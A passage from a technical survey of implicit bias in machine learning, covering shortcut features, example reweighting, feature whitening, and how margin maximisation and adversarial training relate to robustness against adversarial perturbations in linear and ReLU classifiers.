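where V is the average variance within the clusters in each direction. With V = 0, every cluster direction gets a weight of size 1, however few examples it has. With V = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33.

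The result extends to spectral decoupling because a strong penalty keeps all margins near zero, where the logistic loss is approximately log 2 − m/2 for margin m. Adding the penalty λm² and completing the square gives λ(m − 1/(4λ))² plus a constant. This is a square loss with a target margin of 1/(4λ), and changing the target only rescales the weights of a linear classifier. Lim and colleagues prove that as λ grows, the decision boundary approaches that of the square loss.

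This doesn't contradict the equal-margin theorem, which assumes that the stable feature takes exactly the same value on every example of a class. With that assumption, the square loss also gives the shortcut no weight. To see how much the assumption matters, suppose instead that the stable feature is the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and that the shortcut is noiseless and agrees with the label 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the square loss gives:

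| s | Accuracy of the stable feature alone | Shortcut's contribution ÷ stable feature's | Accuracy on new minority examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | above 99.99% | 0.09 | above 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 0.56 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 92.3% | 1.09 | 45% |

The equal-margin theorem describes the first row and the kernel analysis describes the others. In the second row, the stable feature alone would almost certainly separate any training set of ordinary size, but the shortcut still gets some weight. A stable feature can therefore have the right sign on every example without giving equal margins. In the last two rows, the stable feature is noticeably imperfect, so the failure no longer comes only from the choice among perfect fits.

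Real images probably resemble the later rows more than the first, because a network's measure of "bird shape" varies between photographs. If so, we would expect margin control to reduce reliance on the background without removing it, which is consistent with the 80.5% on Waterbirds.

The paper's image experiments don't measure how much margin control helps. Lim and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 separately with cross-entropy, the square loss and spectral decoupling. They defined a "shortcut label" as the network's majority prediction for each group. On Waterbirds, predictions agreed with this label about 83% of the time under all three losses, and with the true label about 82% of the time. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%.

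The two labels differ only for waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and only for blond men in CelebA, so the comparison shows only that the networks got more than half of those examples wrong. The experiments used one strength of spectral decoupling and didn't compare the losses on worst-group accuracy, so they can't rule out gains like those from 2023.

### Why example weights fade, and when they don't

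Giving minority examples more weight in the loss is a simpler remedy, but with the exponential loss on separable data it doesn't change the classifier that training converges to. An example with weight q and margin m has loss q·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log q)), so the weighting is equivalent to subtracting log q from the margin. A weight of 100 subtracts about 4.6. As training continues, all the margins grow without bound and this fixed shift becomes negligible, so the model's parameters converge in direction to the same maximum-margin classifier.

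The logistic loss has the same exponential tail and the same limit. Mor and Carmon cite Byrd and Lipton (2019), among others, for the finding that reweighting has little effect on overparameterised classifiers. But margins grow only like log t, and a shift of 4.6 is still large when they are around 10, so weights can affect the result of a training run of realistic length.

With a polynomial tail, the effect of example weights doesn't fade. If the loss falls like 1/m^K, where m is the margin, weighting an example by q has the same effect as dividing its margin by q^(1/K). Scaling all the margins equally doesn't remove this factor. Puli and colleagues leave open whether their theorem about shortcuts has a counterpart for such losses.

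For example, suppose nine tenths of the examples are (1, 3) and one tenth are (1, −3), all with label +1. With an exponential tail, the limiting direction is (1, 0) for any positive example weights. With a 1/m tail and equal weights, it is about (1, 0.16), so the shortcut (the second coordinate) contributes about half as much as the stable feature. Reweighting is needed here to reach (1, 0) with the 1/m tail, and giving the minority nine times the weight is enough.

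Reweighting may still not prevent memorisation. If the minority examples are (1, −3, 10) and the majority examples are (1, 3, 0), in the same proportions and with a loss whose tail is 1/m, the classifier still gets new minority examples wrong when minority examples are weighted ninefold. Correcting this takes a weight of more than 3,500. A memorised example can get a large margin from its scratch without the classifier changing how it treats the shortcut.

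### Requiring larger margins from some groups

The loss can also divide each example's margin m by a chosen number Δ, which gives log(1 + e^(−m/Δ)). Unlike a weight's effect, the effect of Δ doesn't fade when the tail is exponential, because Δ rescales the margin instead of shifting it. Gradient descent on separable data then finds the direction of the smallest-norm classifier that gives each example a margin of at least its own Δ. In 2021, Kini and colleagues studied losses that rescale margins, both for imbalanced classes and for groups.

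Setting Δ = 1 for the majority and a larger value for the minority can correct the example with the scratch, but only if the minority's Δ is large enough. New minority examples get a positive margin once Δ exceeds 2 for a scratch of size 3, or 22 for a scratch of size 10. The right value depends on how easily the classifier can memorise the exceptions, which is hard to know in advance. This approach also requires group labels in training.

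Mor and Carmon compare methods of this kind for imbalanced classes. Three of their results illustrate the difference between shifting margins and rescaling them:

- Adding a class-dependent constant to the scores inside the training loss has no effect in the limit, for the same reason that weights don't.
- Dividing all of an example's score differences by a number that depends on its own class does change the limit, and their analysis finds that it reduces errors on small classes.
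- Dividing each class's score by its own number changes nothing when there are two classes, and with three or more it can leave some training examples misclassified.

Subtracting a class-dependent constant from the scores after training also helps small classes. Whether it does better than rescaling the margins depends on how strongly each class's features stand out from the noise. But it can't correct for a shortcut, because minority groups usually occur in both classes. For example, raising the score for "cow" helps with cows on sand but harms accuracy on camels on grass.

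### Whitening the features

Changing the optimiser changes the norm that training minimises, but the new norm still depends on the scale of the coordinates. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) instead adapt the norm to the data in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a trained network's features as input. Whitening centres these features, removes the correlations between them and rescales them to have variance 1 in every direction.

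Whitening the features doesn't change which functions a linear classifier can compute, but it changes the norm of the weights that compute them. On the original features, an L2 penalty favours high-variance directions, as in the ridge example, and so does the maximum-margin classifier. These directions often contain the shortcut. A direction with 100 times the variance adds a hundredth as much to the squared norm for the same spread of scores. After whitening, all directions add the same amount.

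Whitening also favors equal margins. On whitened data, the squared norm of a linear classifier equals the average of its squared training margins, up to a factor of n/(n − 1). The maximum-margin classifier therefore has the smallest average squared margin among classifiers whose margins are all at least 1. If some classifier has every margin exactly 1, that average is as small as possible, so that classifier is the maximum-margin one. Holstege and colleagues use this to prove that, in the linear data model with fewer coordinates than examples, whitening selects the classifier that uses only the stable feature.

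They also show that, for a linear model on centred data, spectral decoupling is the same as L2-penalised logistic regression on whitened features. But whitening does not change the solution when the training set contains only (1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 10) and their mirror images, because the maximum-margin classifier already gives all four points a margin of exactly 1.

A second theorem covers data with more noise coordinates than examples. The stable feature and the shortcut each have noise of variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the label and the shortcut's underlying value. As the dataset grows, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the stable feature's tends to

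ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²).

The ratio no longer depends on the shortcut's scale. With ρ = 0.8, it is 0.02 for σ = 0.1 and 0.33 for σ = 0.5, so variation within the classes again leaves some reliance on the shortcut.

Whitening works less well when the number of noise coordinates is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training data, and whitening inflates them until the classifier can use them to memorise. For σ = 0.1, the theorem implies that the noise coordinates change the score of a new example by about 0.1 when there are twice as many noise coordinates as examples, but by about 1, roughly the size of a typical margin, when there are only 1% more. To limit this effect, Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate of the variances.

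They tested whitening on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with contradiction. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for the images and BERT, a 2018 language model, for the sentences, then fitted L2-penalised logistic regression to the final-layer features. They chose the penalty strength from 24 values by class-balanced validation accuracy, without using group labels. The results are averages over ten seeds for the images and five for the sentences.

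On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over unprocessed features. Standardisation, which scales each feature to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between features, lowered it by about 10 points, which put it 23.6 points below whitening. Whitening also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Tests with two other pretrained networks, with three seeds each, gave broadly similar results.

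The gains were smaller when the probe already included a correction for shortcuts. Whitening improved two such methods on Waterbirds, one that fits the probe to group-balanced data and one that gives more weight to examples the network predicts poorly. Most other differences were not significant, and one method became 0.8 points worse on MultiNLI.

Whitening moved the MultiNLI classifier towards lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also cite earlier work showing that whitening can harm generalisation because it discards information about which directions vary most.

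## When is the maximum-margin linear classifier also the hardest to fool?

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of a given size has an exact formula. Suppose an attacker can add any change δ of size at most ε to an input with margin m. The change alters the margin by the label times w·δ. The most the attacker can take away is therefore ε times the largest value of w·δ over changes of size 1. This largest value is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, so the worst-case margin is

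m − ε‖w‖\*.

The dual norm depends on how we measure the change:

- With an L2 limit, the best attack points straight against w, and the dual norm is the L2 norm again.
- An L-infinity limit lets every coordinate change by ε. The attacker moves each one against the sign of its weight, so the dual norm is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights.
- An L1 limit caps the total change over all coordinates. The attacker spends it all on the coordinate with the largest weight, so the dual norm is the L-infinity norm.

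The worst-case margin reaches zero at ε = m/‖w‖\*, the distance to the boundary. So among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the one with the smallest dual norm keeps its nearest training example farthest from the boundary. For L2 attacks, this is by definition the maximum-margin classifier. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, credit this equivalence to work by Ben-Tal and colleagues on robust optimisation.

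An intercept complicates the result slightly. An attacker can't change it, so the dual norm should exclude it. But gradient descent usually minimizes a norm that includes the intercept, so it can converge to a less robust classifier.

### When the attack uses another norm

In the two-point training set, with (1, 3) labelled +1 and (−1, −3) labelled −1, each attack norm has a different winner:

| Weights | Distance, L-infinity attack | Distance, L2 attack | Distance, L1 attack |
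| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1/3) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 2.50 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An L-infinity attack can change each coordinate by up to the same amount. The L2 maximum-margin classifier (0.1, 0.3) fails when that amount reaches 2.5, because the attack can then move (1, 3) to (−1.5, 0.5), where the score is zero. The classifier (0, 1/3) does not fail until the amount reaches 3, because changing the first coordinate does not affect its score. The best classifier against L-infinity attacks therefore gives the stable feature zero weight, and it fails when the shortcut flips.

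The ranking also depends on allowing the same change in both coordinates. If the second coordinate, which is three times as large, may change by three times as much, all classifiers with non-negative weights are equally hard to fool.

### A weight penalty as a worst case

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a norm penalty on the hinge loss is equivalent to a worst case over perturbed training sets. The attacker in their theorem has one budget c for the whole training set, so the sizes of the changes to all the examples must add up to at most c. If the training data are not linearly separable, then for every w and every intercept,

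worst-case total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖\*.

The proof starts from the fact that moving an example by a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖\*. The whole budget therefore adds at most c‖w‖\*. The attacker can achieve this because, under the condition on the data, every classifier gets at least one example wrong. The hinge loss on that example is already rising as its margin falls, so using the whole budget on it adds exactly c‖w‖\*.

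The condition excludes the case of interest here, because non-separable data have no linear zero-loss solution. On separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the two-point set with an L2 budget of 0.5, the weights (2, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) both have a worst-case hinge loss of zero, so the worst-case loss doesn't distinguish between them. Their penalised losses are 1.00 and 0.32, and the minimum is 0.16 at (0.1, 0.3), so the penalty still selects the maximum-margin classifier.

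The budget c also isn't the size of an attack the classifier can withstand on each new input. If an attacker could move every one of n examples by c, the total would be nc, and a penalty that covered every such case could need a coefficient that large. Xu and colleagues consider such a coefficient far too conservative when the disturbances are noise rather than a coordinated attack.

They conclude that the penalty should match the expected disturbance. Using an L2 penalty means assuming that disturbances are the same size in all directions. They suggest checking this assumption by splitting the training set in two, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and choosing the norm from the differences between the halves.

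### Matching the optimiser and the architecture to the attack

Since steepest descent methods maximise the margin in their own norms, the dual norm tells us which attack each one resists best. Faghri and colleagues combined the two results for linear classifiers on separable data, trained with the exponential loss and sufficiently small steps:

| Attack | Optimiser that finds the hardest classifier to fool | Vanishing penalty that finds it |
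| --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity | coordinate descent | L1 |
| L2 | gradient descent | L2 |
| L1 | sign descent | L-infinity |

In experiments on synthetic data with more coordinates than examples, the matching optimiser and the matching penalty both found a maximally robust classifier for each attack. The gap between matched and mismatched methods grew with the number of coordinates per example.

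The architecture can change the matching attack even when the network computes a linear function. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, gradient descent favours weights whose Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the frequencies that make up w) have a small L1 norm. The resulting classifier is the hardest to fool with perturbations whose strength at each frequency is capped. This result assumes training converges, and convergence was slow in the experiment.

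Under some learning-rate schedules, Adam maximises the "L-infinity margin", where L-infinity is the norm of the weights, not of the attack. By duality, this gives robustness to L1 attacks, but not the best robustness to L-infinity attacks, which are the more common test.

Gronich and Vardi found that in linear networks with more than two layers, no fixed norm describes the solution Adam selects at a constant learning rate. There may therefore be no attack norm against which that solution is always the most robust.

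### Training on perturbed examples

Adversarial training replaces each training input with its worst-case perturbed version before every gradient step. For a linear classifier with the exponential loss, an example's loss becomes e^(−m + ε‖w‖\*). This loss can still approach zero if some classifier keeps every training example farther than ε from the boundary.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, analysed gradient descent on this loss. With L2 perturbations of size up to ε, it converges to the same maximum-margin direction as ordinary training but can do so much faster. The component of the weights perpendicular to that direction stays bounded, so the error in direction shrinks as the weights grow. After t steps, the length of the weights is roughly proportional to log t/(γ − ε), where γ is the maximum L2 margin,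 so choosing ε close to γ speeds up the growth. With the best ε for a run of T steps, the error falls about as fast as 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Ignoring data-dependent factors, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps instead of e¹⁰⁰.

The proof assumes that the support vectors span the input space, and the speed-up requires knowing γ fairly precisely. If ε exceeds γ, no classifier can fit all the perturbed examples. The loss then has a single minimiser at finite weights, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus some multiple of the dual norm.

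The speed-up also depends on taking gradient steps. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) found that adversarial training alone and gradient methods on ordinary data may each need exponentially many iterations to reach a large margin, but that combining them avoids this.

With other attack norms, adversarial training changes the final classifier as well as the speed. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved a general version for steepest descent with infinitesimal steps. It converges to the solution with the smallest norm, in the optimiser's own geometry, that gives every perturbed example a margin of at least 1. This is equivalent to minimising

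optimiser's norm of w + λ‖w‖\*

subject to ordinary margins of at least 1, where λ increases with ε. Adversarial training therefore mixes the optimiser's preference with the one that suits the attack.

The two-point set shows how the mixture changes with ε. The table gives the final classifier's distance to the boundary under L-infinity attacks, after training on L-infinity perturbations of size ε:

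| ε in training | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At ε = 0.5, gradient descent weights the stable feature and the shortcut in the ratio 1 to 5, so it relies on the shortcut more than ordinary training does. At ε = 1 and above, it gives the stable feature no weight, because a perturbation of that size can erase the feature. In this dataset, training for more robustness to attacks makes the classifier worse after the shortcut flips.

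All three optimisers give the same result in the last row. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this always happens at the largest feasible ε, so the choice of optimiser matters most at intermediate values of ε. Faghri and colleagues point out that finding the largest feasible ε requires training many models. Training with a small penalty in the matching norm produces the same classifier without this search.

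### Robustness on new examples

The results so far concern distances from the training examples. The classifier that is hardest to fool on those examples may still do worse than another on perturbed new examples, especially if the training set is small.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared L1 and L2 limits on the weights when the attack is L-infinity. With d coordinates, weights of a given L2 norm can have an L1 norm up to √d times as large, so an L2 limit can leave a classifier very exposed. But an L1 limit isn't always better. Their generalisation bounds depend on whether the true weights, which determine the labels, and the inputs are sparse (mostly zeros) or dense:

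| True weights | Inputs | Limit with the better bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | Dense | L1, with or without an attack |
| Sparse | Sparse | similar without an attack, L1 as the attack grows |
| Dense | Dense | similar |
| Dense | Sparse | L2, with or without an attack |

Simulations broadly agreed with these bounds, although L1 did better in one case than the bounds suggested. When the true weights and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the drop in robust accuracy from training data to new data was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent than for gradient descent. With dense weights and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage even under attack.

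When the researchers wrote each weight as u² − v² and trained u and v, gradient descent did about as well as coordinate descent. A small L2 norm of u and v then corresponds to a small L1 norm of the weights, as with weights written as products. The theorem for this case guarantees convergence only to a KKT point, though the researchers expect that convergence to the optimum is provable.

### Large steps

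Li and colleagues also analyze gradient descent with L-infinity perturbations, but only for step sizes below a limit that shrinks exponentially with ε√d. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 coordinates, the exponential factor alone lowers that limit about 22,000-fold.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed this restriction for the logistic loss. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size converges in direction to the smallest-L2-norm classifier that gives every perturbed example a margin of at least 1. The only condition on the data is that some linear classifier gets all the perturbed examples right. After t steps, the error in direction is of order log log t/log t, which improves on the earlier 1/√(log t). No better general rate is possible, because the error shrinks at exactly this rate on a two-point dataset.

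However, larger steps don't reliably reduce the loss faster. In ordinary logistic regression, a well-chosen large step size can reduce the loss to about 1/T² after T steps, and the loss eventually falls at every step. Feng and Paudice proved that neither result holds in general under L-infinity perturbations. For any perturbation size below 2 and any sufficiently large T, they construct a dataset on which the worst-case loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss increases infinitely often.

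Their dataset is a single example with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than ε. An attacker can reverse the small coordinates, so their weights should be zero. But the L1 norm in the loss has a kink at zero, and each step moves those weights across it. The errors are tiny individually, but together they outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. The construction needs 16T⁴ small coordinates for a run of T steps, or 16 trillion for 1,000 steps, so it is a worst case, not typical data. On any fixed dataset that meets the condition, the loss still tends to zero at a rate of about 1/t.

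## Are margin-maximising neural networks robust to adversarial inputs?

For a linear classifier, the margin divided by the weight norm is the distance to the boundary, so maximising this ratio maximises the distance. In a neural network, the distance depends on how fast the output changes as the input moves away from the example, and the weight norm only limits that rate. Moving an input by a distance s changes the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network by at most s times its L2 penalty (half the sum of the squared weights). An example with a margin of 1 is therefore at least 1/penalty from the boundary. A smaller penalty increases this guaranteed minimum, but it can reduce the actual distance.

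*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with d training inputs in d dimensions. Input i is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, and half the labels are +1. The table compares two of the paper's networks with a third that has one neuron per class, for d = 100. All three give every example a margin of exactly 1. The penalties include the biases and are computed after rescaling each neuron's weights to minimise its penalty.

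| Hidden neurons | L2 penalty | Guaranteed distance | Actual distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per example, max(0, 0.2xᵢ − 1) | 102 | 0.01 | 7.07 |
| One per example, max(0, 0.1xᵢ) | 10 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| One per class, max(0, 0.1 × the sum of the class's coordinates) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Any two inputs are 14.14 apart, so no classifier can keep every example more than 7.07 from its decision boundary. The network with the largest penalty reaches this limit, and the network with the smallest penalty has the shortest distance to the boundary.

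The difference in robustness comes from the biases. In the first network, each example activates its own neuron and leaves the others well below their thresholds, so a small change to the input affects only one neuron. In the second network, the other 99 neurons sit exactly at their thresholds. An attacker who starts from a positive example can raise all fifty negative coordinates by 0.2 each, and these small increases add up across fifty neurons. The third network merges the neurons of each class, which lowers the penalty further but also lets the attacker gain by lowering the other positive coordinates, so a change of 0.1 in each of the 100 coordinates is enough.

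### One perturbation for every training example

Gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss converges to the direction of a KKT point, under the conditions given earlier. Vardi and colleagues proved that on some datasets every KKT point is easy to fool. They assume:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, and can have any width.
- The m training inputs all have length √d.
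- The inputs are nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).
- Each class contains at least a fraction c of the examples.

For each KKT point, some multiple z of the label-weighted sum of the inputs, Σyᵢxᵢ, can flip the network's prediction on every training example. Subtracting z from any positive example lowers the output to −1 or below, and adding z to any negative example raises it to 1 or above. The length of z is of order √(d/m)/c.

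A much more robust network exists for the same data, with one neuron per example, as in the first row of the table. If no two different examples have an inner product above qd in absolute value, for some q below 1, the biases can be set so that each neuron's input is 1 on its own example and at most −1 on the others. Changing an example by a vector shorter than (1 − q)√d/4 moves each neuron's input by at most ½, so no neuron switches on or off and the prediction stays the same.

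The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which make each neuron's input weights a linear combination of the training inputs. If a neuron adds to the output, its coefficients are non-negative on positive examples and non-positive on negative ones, and if it subtracts from the output, the signs are reversed. Moving an input against Σyᵢxᵢ therefore lowers the pre-activation of every neuron that adds to the output and raises that of every neuron that subtracts from it. Each change may be small, but they all push the output down.

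Ignoring the biases gives a rough estimate of the perturbation's size. To give a negative example a margin of 1, the subtracting neurons must have a total coefficient of about 1/d on it, because its inner product with itself is d. Over cm negative examples, these coefficients add up to about cm/d. Moving an input by η times the label-weighted sum of the training inputs changes its inner product with each of them by about ηd, so the output falls by about ηcm. Lowering the output from 1 to −1 therefore requires η of about 2/(cm). The sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d has length about √(md), so the perturbation has length about 2√(d/m)/c.

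For 3,000 orthogonal inputs in 10,000 dimensions, split equally between the classes, this is about 7. The network with one neuron per example withstands any change of size up to about 25.

The theorem covers every KKT point, including the network with the smallest norm. So on these datasets a vanishing L2 penalty doesn't make the network robust, even if training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. The direction of the perturbation depends only on the training data, which fits earlier observations that a single perturbation can fool a network on many inputs and that one made for a particular network often fools others.

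Near-orthogonality is a severe restriction. With random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the theorem typically covers only about a dozen examples. Vardi and colleagues extend it to larger datasets in which only the examples with the smallest margin have to be nearly orthogonal, but those examples are hard to identify in advance.

Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs with larger datasets. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on random inputs in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 examples (about 32,000 for d = 1,000). After training, at least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation in the predicted direction, much shorter than √d, reversed the predictions on all of these examples. In a separate test with d examples, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

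The labels in these experiments were random, so the networks had nothing to learn that would carry over to new inputs. Training also continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond the usual stopping point. The weakness could plausibly come from memorising noise.

### Accurate on new examples and still easy to fool

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, answer that suspicion with a theorem about new examples from data that have a real pattern. The data come from k clusters, each with one label. Every cluster centre has length √d, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where σ is at most 1. If P is the largest absolute inner product between two centres, they require

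k·(P + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10.

The training set must have at least k·(ln d)² examples, which is enough to include every cluster with high probability. Its size also has an upper limit, but that limit grows faster than any power of d.

With high probability, every KKT point then classifies almost all new examples correctly, however wide the network is. But a single perturbation of length of order √(d/k)/c, where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters, reverses the prediction on almost all new examples. A different network, with one neuron per cluster, classifies new examples just as reliably, and changing its predictions takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

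The two networks differ by a factor of order √k, so the theorem is no reason for concern when there are few clusters. It also has little bearing on datasets of ordinary size. With σ = 1 and orthogonal centres, the inequality allows fewer than two clusters in a million dimensions and 13 in a hundred million. With tight clusters (σ = 1/√d), it allows 26 in 10,000 dimensions.

Frei and colleagues explain the weakness by comparing the network with a linear classifier. The data are almost certainly linearly separable, because a linear classifier whose weights are the label-weighted sum of the centres classifies nearly every example correctly. When scaled to give margins of about 1, this classifier has a weight norm of about √(k/d), so its boundary is only about √(d/k) from the examples. For 100 orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions, split equally between the classes, no linear classifier can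 keep every centre more than 10 from the boundary, whereas a non-linear one could keep them all 70.7 away. A ReLU network could take advantage of this larger distance, but at a KKT point it is sensitive to changes along all k centres, much as the linear classifier is.

Fitting the training data perfectly does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable to small adversarial changes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, also fits the training set perfectly. When the clusters are tight, it classifies new examples correctly, and fooling it takes a change to the input of order √d.

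### Neurons that average clusters and neurons that separate them

The KKT theorems don't specify what the trained network looks like. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) compare two explicit classifiers for K clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. The "averaging" classifier has two neurons, one along the average direction of the positive centres and one along the average direction of the negative centres. The "separating" classifier has one neuron per cluster and raises each neuron's positive input to a power p of at least 2.

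They prove that both classify new examples accurately when there are enough dimensions and little noise, but that they differ in the size of change that fools them:

| Number of clusters K | Averaging classifier, 1/√K | Separating classifier, √2/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

A power p above 1 makes a neuron almost insensitive to inputs near its threshold. At the centre of a positive cluster, the input to every other neuron is about zero. With p = 2, raising 50 of those inputs to 0.02 adds only 50 × 0.0004 = 0.02 to the neurons' combined output. With p = 1, it adds 1, which is as large as the original margin. The higher power therefore limits the effect of small perturbations, as the biases did in the earlier example.

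Min and Vidal change the activation function to encourage training to find separating neurons. In their polynomial ReLU, a neuron with input weights w and output weight v contributes v·(w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1) when w·x is positive, and zero otherwise. With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, the contribution equals v‖w‖ times the p-th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so a larger p shrinks the contribution of a poorly aligned neuron more.

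A calculation of the L2 penalty suggests where the preference changes. Suppose a class has 50 clusters. A neuron along their average direction has a cosine of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 with each centre. The penalties needed to give every centre an output of 1 are:

| Power p | One averaging neuron | 50 separate neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 354 | 50 |

With the ordinary ReLU, averaging has a far smaller penalty. Above p = 2, separate neurons do.

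In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal conjectured that training by gradient flow ends close to the averaging classifier for p = 1 and close to the separating classifier for p from 3 up to some limit. They expect this when the clusters are tight, the training set is large, the network is wide, the initial weights are very small and training is long.

The proof covers only the early stage of training, while the weights are still small, on a dataset that contains only the exact cluster centres. With p = 1, a neuron that is close to the average direction of its class stays close. With p of 3 or more, it can't get closer to the average than it started, and a neuron near a single centre stays near it. This is because, for p = 1, all the clusters that activate a neuron pull on it equally. For p = 3, the pull is proportional to the squared cosine, so a cluster with a cosine of 0.2 pulls four times as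 hard as one with a cosine of 0.1.

Later work has filled much of the gap. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU. It assumes orthogonal centres, fixed output weights and small initial weights, and analyses gradient descent for a finite time, not only in the limit. Each neuron's weights become close to an equal average of the cluster centres. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) credits a separate 2025 paper by Min and Vidal with proving that gradient flow with the polynomial ReLU finds robust solutions on clustered data.

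Li and colleagues also suggest using finer labels, which leaves the activation function unchanged. If the training labels name the cluster and not just the class, the network can no longer treat all the clusters in a class alike. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network then learns the individual cluster centres, and that combining its outputs gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order √d, the best possible order. With ordinary labels, the classifier withstands only changes of order √(d/k). They report that finer labels also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. This remedy requires someone to know the clusters and label them.

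Min and Vidal tested the polynomial ReLU in three settings. On synthetic data with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks trained from tiny initial weights ended close to the classifiers the conjecture predicts, and the network with p = 3 was much more robust than the one with p = 1.

They then trained networks with 500 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, a task in which each digit forms a natural cluster within its class. Robustness to L-infinity attacks improved as p increased, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher with p above 1 than with the ordinary ReLU. In the third test, they grouped the 256 object classes of Caltech256 into 10 arbitrary superclasses and trained polynomial ReLU networks on features from a pretrained ResNet-152. Accuracy and robustness both increased with p.

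These gains don't confirm the explanation, though. The digit networks started from ordinary initial weights rather than tiny ones, and their neurons didn't learn individual digits. The polynomial ReLU also improved robustness when each of the ten digits had its own label, which left no known clusters within a class. Min and Vidal suggest another reason for the improvement on real images: the hidden features keep more independent directions when p is larger. They leave the theory to future work.

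### Directions that the training data never use

Networks can also be vulnerable because training leaves part of the initial weights unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a subspace of the input space, such as images in which some pixels are always black. Changing a pixel that is black in every training image can't make a picture of one class look more like a picture of the other, so a classifier that responds to the change makes an avoidable mistake.

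As in a linear model, gradient steps never change the part of a neuron's input weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. That part keeps its random initial value, so the network's output responds to input changes in these perpendicular directions, even though no training example has a component in them.

Melamed and colleagues measure this response for a ReLU network with m hidden neurons in d dimensions. They train only the first layer, with standard initial weights of variance 1/d. If ℓ of the d directions are perpendicular to the data and k neurons are active on a given input, then with high probability the output's gradient in those directions has length at least

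√(kℓ/(2md)).

When half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35. A typical input in 784 dimensions, with coordinates of size around 1, has length about 28. If the output on that input is 3 and the gradient stays roughly constant, a change of length about 8.5 in the unused directions would reverse the prediction.

A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee a successful perturbation, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove that one exists, and that the same direction (up to sign) works for every input in the subspace. The perturbation's required length is proportional to the network's output on the input. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which for 784-pixel images allows at most three hidden neurons.

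This weakness has a different cause from the averaging of clusters. At a KKT point the input weights are combinations of the training inputs, so they have no component outside the subspace. Longer training shrinks the leftover weights relative to the useful ones, but very slowly, as with a bad starting point in a linear model.

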